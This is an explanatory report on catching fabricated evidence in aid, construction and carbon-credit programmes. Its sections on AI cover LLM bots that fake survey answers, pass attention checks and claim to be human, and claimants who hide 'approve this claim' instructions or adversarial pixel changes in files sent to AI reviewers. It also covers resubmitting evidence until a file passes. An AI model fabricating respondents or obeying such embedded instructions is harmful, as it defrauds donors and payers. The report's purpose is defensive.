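People who steal aid have had little need for generated documents. Local officials who could send WFP just a total had no reason to invent names, and a gatekeeper who takes half of a real payment needs no false document. Better checks may change this. Inventing households takes more work when a register requires a name, age, family history and photograph for each recipient, but a language model and an image generator can produce all four. Fake recipients would then face the fingerprint check, which is harder to pass because a real person has to provide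 the print.

### Invented survey answers

Donors also rely on surveys to learn whether families received aid and what they did with it. An interviewer, or *enumerator*, may have to walk for hours to reach a home, and can avoid the walk by making up the answers. The C-Quest case involved the same kind of fabrication, but prosecutors say managers ordered it.

The usual statistical test for copied interviews compares every pair of forms and counts the identical answers. In a survey of 100 questions, two real families in one village might agree on 60. If an enumerator copies a genuine interview and changes ten answers, the two forms will agree on 90, which stands out even among the 499,500 pairs in a survey of 1,000 homes. Supervisors also look for contradictory answers, such as a couple reporting that they have no children but received infant food.

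An enumerator can defeat both tests with one request to a language model, asking for forty families that differ in size, age and livestock, with consistent answers within each family. Fabricating such a varied set of interviews used to take care.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, measured how convincing such answers can be in online surveys. Westwood built a program that works through a survey in a loop:

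1. It assigns itself an age, sex, income, education and state, drawn at random to reflect the US census.
2. It reads each question and sends it to a language model with this profile and all the earlier answers.
3. It enters the model's answer after a realistic reading time, with humanlike mouse movements and typing errors.

The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. When told to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. The respondents it invented were also coherent. Richer ones paid more rent, and those over 65 had children but spent no time at children's sports events. On a quiz about state capitals, those with postgraduate degrees scored 95.5%, and those who had not finished high school scored 30%.

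### How many respondents are machines

A test in which a program passes a survey's checks doesn't show that many real respondents are programs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that a program must also keep up an account on a survey platform for months without arousing suspicion, which Westwood did not test. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies looked AI-written, compared with 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool.

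An independent estimate is higher. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to find out which ones real people fail, and kept five. One checks typing rhythm, and others hide an instruction in transparent text that only a program would read, or set a task that a program does suspiciously well. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people who looked up answers or pasted text, so these figures are not a count of machines.

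The tests caught every program whose designer hadn't seen them. One designer with full access to the tests built a program that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid a respondent $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such fraud is unprofitable, and advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

Neither point should reassure an aid donor much. A field interview can cost far more than $6.23 once it includes a vehicle and a day's wages. A dishonest enumerator also doesn't need a program that operates the survey. They can read the model's answers off one phone and type them into another, with a person's typing rhythm and mistakes. The tests are designed to detect a program entering the answers, so they would miss this.

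People can fabricate surveys on a large scale without AI. In February and March 2026, three men pleaded guilty to conspiracy over false market research data from two US companies, Op4G and Slice. According to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire, the companies paid people they called "ants" small fees to pose as genuine respondents. They told the ants how to answer the screening questions, how long to spend on each survey and how to hide their location. Between 2014 and early 2025, the companies billed clients more than $10 million for work tainted with this data. In later years, such work brought in about 90% of their revenue. The prosecutors don't mention AI, but a program like Westwood's could do the ants' work, leaving investigators with fewer potential witnesses.

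The best remaining check on an enumerator is to revisit some of the homes. If a supervisor revisits ten of an enumerator's 200 homes at random, and half of the interviews are invented, the chance of missing the fraud is about 0.1%. If only 10% are invented, the chance is about 35%. The check works however convincing the generated interviews are, provided the enumerator doesn't learn which homes the supervisor will choose.

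### Reaching recipients directly

A donor can learn more from a few recipients it reaches itself than from a thousand records that pass through the local organisation.

In a *random call-back*, somebody outside the delivery chain phones recipients chosen at random and asks what they received, when, and whether they had to give any of it away. If 10% of families lost food and all of them said so, 30 calls would reach at least one of them 96% of the time. If only one victim in five dared to say so, the chance of hearing about a loss would fall to 45%. Calls cost little, but a caller who completes 20 a day needs 20 working days to complete 400. They also leave out people without phones, who are often the poorest. A local organisation that supplies the phone numbers could list accomplices, and speech software could one day answer for hundreds of invented recipients. The numbers should therefore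 come from the phone company or a separate registration. The Myanmar cookstove audits had a similar weakness if local staff arranged the video calls.

Mobile money gives the donor a second record, held by the phone company. The donor can see whether each payment arrived, and later transfers may show what happened to the money. If 200 women each send $30 to the same number within an hour of being paid, somebody is probably taking a cut. A gatekeeper who insists on banknotes avoids creating those transfers, although 200 withdrawals at one shop in an afternoon would still look odd. U4 describes a mobile money programme that remained at risk because community leaders had registered the recipients without any independent check.

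Market prices can help check a delivery because they come from traders, who have no stake in the waybill. If 200 tonnes of grain reached a district, families would buy less and the price should fall compared with similar districts nearby. If it doesn't, that suggests the food never came, though a bad harvest or a closed road could also keep the price up. A lower price doesn't show who got the grain, because stolen grain sold locally lowers it too.

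Monitors can also check markets for aid goods. In Somalia they found UNICEF nutrition supplies in 17 of 51 markets. As the Ethiopian resales show, it matters how the goods got there. Two hundred unopened sacks from one consignment in a trader's store suggest theft in bulk, while a single sack on a stall may have been sold by the family that received it. Marks on the sacks would help to show which happened, but WFP's auditors found sacks with missing or faded marks everywhere they went in Ethiopia.

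Unannounced visits can settle most of these questions but are the hardest to arrange. In a war zone a monitor may need permits and armed escorts, so the people under inspection often know the date in advance. U4 cites a WFP registration exercise in Somalia that security personnel threatened to stop unless they or their relatives were added to the list.

### Protecting the people who answer

Complaint lines depend on reports from people who risk the most by complaining. In a survey cited by U4, 65% of those who had used a complaint channel in Somalia said they got no reply. In Ethiopia, five WFP offices covered about 60% of its sites but accounted for only 2% of the feedback it received in 2024. Remoteness and poor phone coverage explain part of that gap, so a verifier should not take a lack of complaints as evidence that recipients are satisfied.

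Reuters' *Taliban use force to divert international aid, US watchdog says* (2025) describes a report by SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan. SIGAR said that an Afghan aid worker was killed for exposing the diversion of food to a Taliban military training camp, but it could not confirm who killed the worker. The Taliban denied diverting aid.

Recipient lists are also dangerous because an armed group that obtains one can learn who depends on aid and where they live. In February 2024 aid organisations reported that the Taliban had demanded access to such lists, according to KabulNow (2025). After a leak, a family can change its phone number but not its fingerprints. Auditors still need some of the same records. U4 reports that Somalia's auditor general could not fully verify $153.8 million in payments because WFP hadn't provided complete recipient records. One compromise is to let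 auditors match records inside the agency's system without taking a copy, and to store names separately from fingerprints and phone numbers.

Callers should phone enough people in each camp that a gatekeeper can't guess who complained, and should never pass individual answers to the local organisation. They can also make a single answer meaningless to anyone who overhears it. The caller asks the recipient to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answer truthfully whether anybody took part of the aid. About half will say "yes" because of the coin alone. If 65% say it, the estimated share who lost aid is:

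2 × 65% − 100% = 30%

Nobody can tell which individuals lost anything, but the margin of error is roughly double that of a direct question, about nine percentage points either way with 400 calls. Recipients also have to understand the rule and trust it. The method gives some warning of coaching, because far fewer than half will say "yes" if a gatekeeper has told everyone to say that nothing was taken.

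## Using AI to review the evidence

A ministry building 300 schools receives 2,400 pictures a month if each school is photographed monthly from eight fixed viewpoints. An engineer who spends two minutes on each picture needs 80 hours to look at them all, not counting time spent on invoices. An AI model can look at every picture on the day it arrives. Even if all the pictures are genuine, the model still has to judge whether they show what the contractor claims.

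### From eight photographs to a percentage

One of the schools is 20 metres long and 8 metres wide, with walls three metres high. After subtracting the doors and windows, the drawings call for 140 square metres of wall, which the contract prices at $200 per square metre in this invented example. The contractor claims the full $28,000. An automated review could work like this:

1. A language model reads the drawings and lists the length, height and openings of each wall.
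2. Software finds the corners and windows in each photograph, matches them with the drawings and works out where the camera stood. It can then lay the outline of the planned walls over the picture.
3. An image model labels each patch inside the outline as finished, unfinished or not visible.
4. An ordinary program adds up the areas. It finds 112 square metres finished, 14 unfinished at the back, and 14 hidden behind a stack of timber.
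5. The result is that the photographs confirm 80% of the claim, contradict 10% and leave 10% open.
6. The engineer certifies $22,400, rejects $2,800 and asks for another photograph before deciding on the last $2,800.

The "not visible" label in step 3 is easy to leave out. *Agent2BIM* (2026), a study of ways to turn site recordings into digital building models, notes that AI models that read both text and images measure poorly and can describe plausible things they have not observed. A model that has to give a single percentage may treat the wall behind the timber as if it looked like the rest.

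If the ministry has no usable drawings, it can give the model a series of pictures instead. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) describes a method in which each reference picture has a progress value, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end. The model finds the reference closest to the new picture, decides whether the new one is earlier or later, and estimates its progress value. The study includes unanswerable cases to test whether a model gives a number anyway. It covers general tasks rather than construction. A building that looks 80% finished also may not have used 80% of its budget, because wiring, drains and foundations cost money but hardly show.

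*Automatic Drywall Analysis for Progress Tracking and Quality Control in Construction* (2025) reports that most camera-based methods classify work only as "finished" or "not finished", which is of little use for a wall that is 90% built.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

*Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (2025) describes a mid-rise building in Texas where software sorted weekly site pictures by the kind of work they showed. The researchers combined these labels with laser scans to estimate how complete each activity was. In a test on 1,100 pictures kept out of training, the software sorted 89.1% correctly.

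Some of the software's mistakes matter more than others. In 12 pictures, workers were placing steel bars, but the software labelled this formwork stripping, which means removing the moulds after the concrete has set. A payer who relied on that label would pay for concrete that nobody had poured. The study doesn't compare the software with human inspectors, and it covers only one building, which would look very different from a block school in another country.

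Accuracy also falls as scenes get more crowded. *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) tested a system that looks for safety violations, a related task. Its score dropped from 92.2% in the first of three scenarios to 78.6% in the third, where hazards overlapped and people worked at height. It missed more violations there and flagged more safe scenes. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, fell from 87.2% to 76.2%.

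The best comparison with professionals is for step 1, reading quantities from drawings. *Handoff-H1* (2026) tested an AI system against professional estimators on ten sets of house plans. The system scored 81.6 on a combined measure, and the estimators averaged 77.6. But its precision, the share of matched items that were right, was 78.8%, against 87.9% for the estimators. It also matched about a third more items, so for every 300 items an estimator matched with 36 mistakes, the system matched roughly 400 with 85 mistakes. A builder preparing a bid may prefer the fuller list, but a verifier who used it to reject payments would start more disputes with honest contractors. The test covered only housing, with one professional's list for each set of plans.

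Few studies test whether an AI reviewer works in places missing from its training data. *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026) aims to find unplanned building in Indian cities, but its method was tested on two collections of images from elsewhere. The researchers conclude that their results do not show the method would work in India. They also say that satellite images alone can't show that a building is unplanned. An official also needs the plans and permits in force on the date of the image, and a person has to make the final decision. *iVISION-2DCD* (2026) provides a year of drone pictures of one large building site, including some taken in snow. Its makers built it because no comprehensive collection of that kind existed, so before its release in July, buyers had little to test a supplier's software on.

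A forest map can be accurate almost everywhere and still give the wrong figure for forest loss. Suppose a project covers 10,000 hectares and has lost 200. The software finds 80% of the lost forest and wrongly marks 2% of the intact forest as lost. It is right about 97.6% of the area, yet it reports a loss of 356 hectares, nearly double the actual loss. Software that missed half the lost forest but marked no intact forest as lost would be right about 99% of the area and report only 100 hectares, which would earn the developer too many credits.

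An analyst can correct the total by checking random points on sharper images, some where the map shows loss and some where it shows forest. In the first case, about 45% of the area marked as lost really is lost, as is about 0.4% of the area marked as forest. Applying these shares to the mapped areas gives the true total of 200 hectares. But only about two of 500 random points in the marked forest would land on missed clearing, so a reliable estimate of what the map missed takes thousands of points.

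### Reports, receipts and outside records

To check a document, a reviewer can turn each requirement into a question for the model. *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompts that allow four answers: yes, no, unclear and not applicable. Some prompts also required the model to give the line numbers it relied on, so a person can check the answer quickly. Another told the model to play three experts who vote. Three votes from one model are likely to share the same mistakes, so a verifier shouldn't count them as three independent opinions. The study used models from 2023, so its prompts are more useful now than its scores.

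A model can also extract the figures from a file and compare them, so it could repeat for every project the comparison that CarbonPlan made between cash flow tables and sensitivity analyses. *Agent350* (Niparko, 2025) describes an AI agent (a model that carries out a series of steps with software tools) at Charm Industrial, a company that stores carbon by pumping plant-based oil underground. Every night the agent checks the day's records for empty fields and for batches whose mass is more than two standard deviations from the historical average. One night it flagged a batch of about 50.5 tonnes of oil with a recorded loss of 16.3 tonnes, or 32%. Staff found that someone had mistyped a number.

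Charm chose the agent's checks, supplies its data and sells the credits, although Niparko calls the agent "unbiased" and "independent". The agent is good at catching honest mistakes but would be weak at catching deliberate misreporting. If real batches average 50 tonnes with a standard deviation of 3, somebody could invent figures between 50 and 56 tonnes that average 53, and no batch would be flagged. Once those figures join the history, they raise both the average and the limit for later batches.

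An agent can do more if it fetches records the claimant doesn't control. For the school, it could look up the cement dealer in the company register, download archived satellite images, and check whether it rained heavily on the day the contractor says the crew poured the floor. ABC's reporters did this kind of work for the two Hobart invoices, and an agent could do it for every invoice. The agent should save a copy of each record it uses, so that a person can confirm the model didn't make one up.

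### Plausible files

A reviewing model that checks only whether a file looks right measures how closely the file resembles genuine ones, and generators learn to produce that resemblance. If the reviewer passes 95% of honest files and 90% of fabricated ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which should barely change the ministry's confidence that a file is honest. A generated file may even score higher than an honest one, as generated paperwork can in a consistency check.

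Checking photographs against the drawings doesn't solve this, because a contractor can give the same drawings to an image generator and get a picture that matches them window for window. Checking a report against a checklist has the same problem, because the report can be written to satisfy the checklist. Human readers can be fooled too. CDR.fyi (2026), which follows the carbon removal market, warns that AI makes it easier to produce work that looks authoritative but contains subtle technical errors, and that junior staff may not know enough to notice them.

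The useful comparisons are with things the claimant can't see or change, such as the supplier's own copy of an invoice or files submitted by other claimants. A mason's measurements would also work, but the reviewing model can't take them.

### Trying until something passes

A claimant who may resubmit as often as they like needs to get lucky only once. Suppose a reviewer stops 95% of false claims, so that 5% of false attempts pass, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance of passing at least once in *n* attempts is:

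1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance of passing at least once, if 5% of false attempts pass | If 1% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

Real attempts aren't independent. If a program always gives the same picture the same score, resubmitting it achieves nothing, so the claimant has to change something each time, which is easy with a generator. Explaining each rejection makes the problem worse. If the first attempt has a 5% chance of passing and each explanation raises the next attempt's chance by five percentage points, the claimant has a 56% chance of passing within five attempts. Without explanations, at a constant 5% chance per attempt, it would take sixteen attempts to reach the same chance.

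If the pass mark is fixed, a claimant who is rejected enough times learns which angle, invoice format or moisture reading gets through, and can use that knowledge in every later claim or sell it to others.

Carbon registries already run this kind of loop, for good reasons. Isometric, a registry that mainly certifies carbon removal, introduced AI checks in its Certify software in September 2025. According to *AI-assisted validation in Certify* (Sitarska, 2025), the software finds missing evidence and unmet requirements in a project's design before a human verifier sees it. The supplier corrects the submission, and the software checks it again. Other firms sell such help directly to claimants. Carbon Pulse's *Startup launches AI platform aimed at easing carbon credit certification process* (2026) describes one that lets developers look for compliance gaps before they submit. Verra plans to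 publish its reviewers' "red flag" checklists, according to its *Stakeholder Update Webinar April 2026 Recap* (2026).

Most gaps in a claim's evidence are honest mistakes. A scheme should tell a developer at once if a calibration certificate is missing, and a published list of required documents saves everybody time. Giving the same feedback on checks for false evidence could help forgers pass them. A scheme could tell claimants which documents are missing and let them correct those as often as they need. If a photograph or set of readings seems suspicious, it could send the claim to a person without revealing why. Honest claimants still need a way to appeal, and the person who hears the appeal can give reasons.

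Limiting attempts also helps, because a false claim with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The limit has to apply to the wall or the plot of forest, not the account, because a claimant can open a second account. It won't stop a claimant who practises at home on a similar model, since the ministry has no record of those attempts. The scheme should also keep every version of the evidence, because a window that moves between two versions of the same photograph is more useful to the verifier than either picture's score. Certify records which issues came up and how the supplier resolved them, so the verifier can see whether a missing reading turned up on the fourth try.

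Random extra questions make it harder to prepare answers in advance. After the file is submitted, the system might request the third delivery note from a randomly chosen month, or a new photograph of a particular lintel. A language model can write a missing delivery note in seconds, so the best questions have answers that the ministry can check with someone else, such as the supplier.

### Files that talk to the reviewer

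Language models take in their instructions and the documents they review as one stream of text, and they don't reliably keep the two apart. A claimant can exploit this by adding an instruction to approve the report to the report itself. The instruction may be in white type on a white page, in the file's metadata, or on a signboard in a photograph. Researchers also hide instructions in online surveys to catch machine respondents.

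A picture can mislead an image model even if it contains no text. Someone who has a copy of the model can compute tiny changes to the pixels that people don't notice but that change the model's answer from "unfinished" to "finished". Someone without a copy can search for such changes by submitting many versions, which is another reason to limit the number of submissions.

The main defence is to separate reading a report from deciding on it. One model reads the report and enters values such as 400 blocks, 12 May and the dealer's registration number in a form with fixed fields. An ordinary program then compares those values with the contract and with outside records. A sentence such as "approve this claim" has no field to go into. Text in the report could still make the model enter 4,000 blocks instead of 400, so the comparison with the dealer's own copy is still necessary. The model that reads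 files should also be unable to release money.

A second defence is to read each document twice, once from the text stored in the file and once from an image of the page as a person would see it. Words that appear only in the stored text should be checked. Some are harmless, such as image descriptions for blind readers. But a hidden instruction to approve a payment has few innocent explanations and is stronger evidence against the claimant than any plausibility score.

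As with detectors, people also need to check a random sample of the claims that passed. If 1% of passed claims are false, a thorough check of 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checkers shouldn't see the model's score first, because they may simply agree with it. The ministry can also use their results to estimate how often the model is wrong in its own district, which no published test can show.

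### Where programmes use it

India's rural housing scheme, PMAY-G, probably runs AI review on a larger scale than any other construction programme described here. Families build their own houses and receive instalments as the work advances, and an official photographs each stage, recording the time and place. The scheme has completed 29.9 million houses (Press Information Bureau, *PMAY-G*, 2026). The ministry's statement to parliament, *Introduction of AwaasPlus App under PMAY-G* (Ministry of Rural Development, 2025), describes the AI checks. One model checks pictures of a finished house for permanent walls and roofs, temporary ones, windows, doors, people and the scheme's logo, and recommends a final picture for approval. Another scores each house's similarity to others nearby, to find cases where one house was photographed for two families.

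The first check looks for a list of visible parts, and a generated picture of a house would show all of them. The second compares a claim with other people's claims, so it catches recycled pictures well. It may also flag honest neighbours who used the same design, which the scheme encourages by offering standard designs. The government has given no error rates for either check.

Officers are also supposed to inspect about 10% of houses at block level and 2% at district level, as far as possible. India's national auditor visited 2,178 houses in one state and found some that the scheme's software wrongly listed as completed (CAG, 2025). Those records may be older than the AI checks, so the audit doesn't show how well those checks work. The Ministry of Rural Development's *Transparency under Pradhan Mantri Awas Yojana* (2025) reports only 2,486 complaints of irregularities through the national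 complaints portal in nine years, or about one for every 12,000 completed houses. As with WFP's complaint lines in Ethiopia, a low count doesn't show that little went wrong.

The Philippine public works department and space agency also plan to develop AI monitoring tools together under their satellite agreement, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PhilSA, DPWH integrate AI and satellite analytics in infrastructure tracking*. They have published no accuracy results.

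Carbon registries have gone further with documents. Isometric now advertises that AI agents review every data point and pass the cases that need judgement to experts. *Isometric Raises $40 Million to Expand AI-Based Certification* (Carrilho, 2026) lists sensor readings, satellite data, fuel receipts and laboratory results among the evidence the agents compare. Verra's *April 2026 Stakeholder Update Webinar* (2026) sorts its review steps into automated, system-assisted and human ones, and compares a digital cookstove review with a traditional one. The digital review took 63 days instead of 163 and produced nine findings instead of eleven. Fewer findings could mean a cleaner submission or a less thorough review, and two projects are too few to show which. Verra's *July 2026 Stakeholder Update Webinar Presentation Slides* (2026) add that automated checks let reviewers concentrate on exceptions,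 but a competent forger will try to submit evidence that the checks don't flag.

### Who answers for a mistake

In the carbon market, nobody has settled who is liable when software misses a false claim. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality rules for carbon credits, brought auditors, registries and developers together to discuss the oversight of validation and verification bodies (VVBs), the auditors that check carbon projects. ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) found that AI tools can help with desk reviews but do not replace professional judgement, and left their role in future oversight to later work. Demand for these tools is understandable, because a 2025 count found only about 80 approved VVBs across 14 crediting programmes.

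Accountability is uneven even for ordinary human errors. The ICVCM group recommended a scale of responses, from a correction plan for small errors to suspension for serious ones. In severe cases of over-issuance, a VVB would have to help compensate for the excess credits in proportion to its share of the blame. Participants warned that a VVB's liability on a large project can be out of proportion to its fee. The group also wants to stop developers from changing auditors while the first one's questions are still open, a practice known as opinion shopping, which is similar to resubmitting evidence to an AI reviewer until it passes.

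AI adds the software's supplier as another party to these disputes. If the registry's software clears a set of false receipts and the VVB relies on it, the VVB can blame the registry, the registry can point to the VVB's signature, and the supplier can point to its terms of use. Isometric selects and pays its verifiers itself, so they do not depend on the project developer for work. However, a verifier who contradicts Certify is then contradicting a product of the company that pays them.

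While the question remains open, a programme can limit the damage from a mistake. *Verra's First DMRV Solar Project Pushes Carbon Credits into the Digital Era* reports that in Verra's digital pilot, the registry holds back 20% of the credits until the project passes a full traditional verification after a year. If the software approved 100,000 credits when the right number was 80,000, the 20,000 held back would cover the whole error.

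## Inspecting on site and paying the inspectors

An inspector on site can push a wall, measure it and drill into it, so the contractor can't use generated images to deceive the inspector. Site visits cost far more than looking at files, so a payer can afford only some visits and has to choose which sites to inspect. The payer also has to decide who hires the inspector, because an inspector who depends on the claimant for work has a reason to approve the claim.

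### Which sites to visit

Random selection gives every site the same chance of a visit. If a share *f* of all works is false and inspectors visit *n* works at random, the chance that they find at least one false work is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fraction f of the reported works are false, each random visit has a 1 − f chance of finding a genuine one, and n visits have a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding only genuine ones. The table applies this formula to Khandwa, the Indian district that reported 129,046 water works, assuming that inspectors visited a random 1% of them, about 1,290, and recognised every false one.

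| Share of works that are false | Number of false works | Chance of finding at least one | False works found, on average | False works nobody visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 129 | 72% | 1 | 128 |
| 1% | 1,290 | Over 99.99% | 13 | 1,277 |
| 10% | 12,905 | Practically certain | 129 | 12,776 |

If 1% of the works were false, inspecting 1% of all the works would almost certainly reveal some of the false ones but leave 99% of them unvisited. Rejecting only the 13 that inspectors found would barely hurt whoever invented the rest. A payer can instead use the sample to estimate the share of false works and reduce the whole payment by that share.

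Scaling up this way gives a dishonest claimant a strong reason to tidy up the sampled sites, as in the stove example. The payer should therefore publish how often it inspects but keep the dates and places secret. A contractor who knows that inspectors visit one school in five, but not which, has to build them all to be sure of passing. If the contractor gets the list a week ahead, it can send one crew to work on only those schools. Where inspectors need a permit or an escort, they can apply to visit ten villages and choose one on the morning of the visit.

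A random sample can also miss fraud concentrated in one place. If inspectors check a random 1% of works, a block with 200 works gets two visits on average and has about a 13% chance of getting none. Drawing a minimum number of sites from every block ensures that no block is skipped.

Inspectors find more false claims if they go where something already looks wrong, such as a plot that is empty in archived satellite images. Suppose 100 of 2,000 schools are false, and reviewers flag 200 schools, 50 of them false. Inspectors would find about 5 false schools in 100 random visits, and about 25 in 100 visits to flagged schools. But if they visited only flagged schools, the other 50 false ones would never be visited, and contractors would soon learn what gets a school flagged. With 70 visits to flagged schools and 30 to others chosen at random, inspectors would find about 18, and no contractor could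 rule out a visit.

### How large the penalty must be

Inspections deter a false claim if the claimant expects to lose by making it. Let *G* be the gain from a successful false claim, *F* the penalty and *p* the chance that the payer catches it. A successful cheat keeps *G*, and one who gets caught receives no payment and pays *F*. On average, cheating loses money if p × F is greater than (1 − p) × G, which means:

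F > G × (1 − p) ÷ p

To deter a false claim, the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain if the chance of getting caught is 1%, or 4 times the gain if it is 20%. For a contractor who gains $1,000 by claiming for a pit that nobody dug, that means a penalty of more than $99,000 or $4,000. A small contractor might be able to pay $4,000 but could hardly pay $99,000, so some other deterrent is needed when the chance of getting caught is only 1%.

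Checking 20% of Khandwa's works would take about 25,800 visits, or a year's work for about 27 inspectors making four visits a day. A 1% check needs only one or two inspectors, and it can still make large frauds risky if a single missing pit costs the contractor every payment and all future contracts. A contractor who invents 100 pits has a 63% chance of having at least one of them checked. The penalty does little to deter a thousand people who each invent one pit, because each has only a 1% chance of being checked.

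The *p* in the formula is the probability that an inspector visits, notices and reports the problem, and that the payer acts on the report. If the visit rate is 20%, inspectors notice and report half the problems at the sites they visit, and the payer acts on half the reports, *p* is 5% and the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain.

### Indonesia: core samples from village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested what happens when the chance of an audit rises from 4% to certainty. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its usual annual budget. The programme paid in three instalments and required an open village meeting to approve the accounts before it released the second and third. Only 30 to 50 people usually came, most of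 them from the village elite.

Olken randomly chose 283 of the villages to be audited with certainty. The villages learned this after the programme had awarded the money but before anyone had bought materials. The government's audit agency then carried out the audits and read the results to an open meeting.

Olken also needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the auditors. After construction, a separate team of engineers dug core samples from each road to estimate how much material it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages to estimate what the road should have cost. Olken counted the gap between that estimate and the village's accounts as missing money. Some material is lost even on an honest project, so the team built test roads to measure normal losses and adjusted for them. Because the engineers measured the gravel itself, the method could detect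 a contractor who had used too little, even if his invoices were perfect.

On average, 24% of the reported spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 of a typical grant. An earlier version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that the audits saved more than enough to be cost-effective.

But almost 20% of the spending was still missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. Most of the auditors' findings were about procedure and didn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. An audit was therefore certain, but punishment was much less likely. Some corruption may also have changed form, because project officials in the audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives.

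Olken also tried to strengthen checking by villagers. Hundreds of invitations in each village raised attendance at meetings by about 40%, and some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure reduced the missing money by a statistically significant amount overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers know what they earned, but had no effect on the money missing from materials, which made up about three quarters of the spending. The comment forms helped only where schools distributed all of them, bypassing the village government. Complaint lines and social audits may also need to bypass local officials.

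### Gujarat: auditors the plants didn't choose

An audit can also fail because the auditor reports something false. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines this problem in Gujarat, India, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator.

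Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings, despite apparently strict rules. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which at most plants was less than the cost of taking and analysing the readings. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could withdraw a firm's licence for inaccurate reports.

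Over two years, the researchers changed the system for a random half of 473 plants in two industrial regions:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency measured a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate, but the visits were unannounced.
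4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the agency's.

Towards the end, the agencies also made unannounced measurements at some plants under the old system. These showed that 29% of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the difference did not come from hiring more honest firms.

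The plants in the new system also cut their pollution. In a separate survey about six months after the last audit, their average pollution was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) below that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They did find some evidence, outside the random comparison, that the accuracy pay itself helped. A second team could also check the work by measuring the same chimney or drain, which isn't possible for the baseline of a forest carbon project.

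### Carbon auditors and the 95 projects

Most carbon projects still use a system like Gujarat's old one, in which the developer chooses and pays the VVB. Cynthia Giles, a former adviser to the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Science* that such auditors cannot guarantee the quality of credits (*Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, 2025).

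Their longer study examined 95 projects on Verra's registry that earlier research or reporting had found to overstate their credits. Mongabay, an environmental news site, reports that about two thirds of Verra's accredited auditors helped approve them. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025) gives the figure as 64% of the auditors still active in December 2024. This suggests that the problem extends beyond a few bad firms.

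Giles told Mongabay that an audit can favour the client even when the auditor is honest. She counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. If 20 of them each raised the number of credits by 2%, the total would rise by almost half, although each judgement would look reasonable on its own.

Verra objected that the study began with projects already known to be flawed. This is a fair objection to using the study to estimate a failure rate, because its 95 projects are less than 4% of those Verra has registered. But the 4% is not a failure rate either, since nobody has examined every other project as closely. Coglianese and Giles point out in their reply, reproduced in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, that their argument also rests on an extensive review of research into auditor bias.

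Verra also said that four VVBs had handled most of the validations that turned out to have problems. This is compatible with the 64% figure, because a few firms can do most of the flawed work while many others do a little. Verra has suspended four VVBs over 37 rice projects and cites this as proof that its oversight works. Since 2024 it has also scored auditors on consistency, accuracy and adherence to its standards.

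Verra argued that the developer was to blame for C-Quest's alleged fraud, and that the forest projects had problems with their methodologies, not their auditors. Both points have some force, because repaired stoves and a baseline that followed the old rules could also pass an honest audit. But that also supports Giles and Coglianese's argument that an audit doesn't guarantee a credit.

The sharpest disagreement is about how auditors are paid. Verra wrote that the party seeking certification typically pays for the audit in other industries too, and asked, "Who else would?" Following Gujarat's example, a registry could collect the audit fee from every developer and hire the VVBs itself, so developers would still pay but would not choose their auditors. In a 2024 report, the credit-rating firm Renoster proposed a global fund, random selection of auditors, and bonuses for finding overclaimed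 credits. Gujarat's accuracy pay seems safer than such bonuses, which would reward auditors for exaggerating problems.

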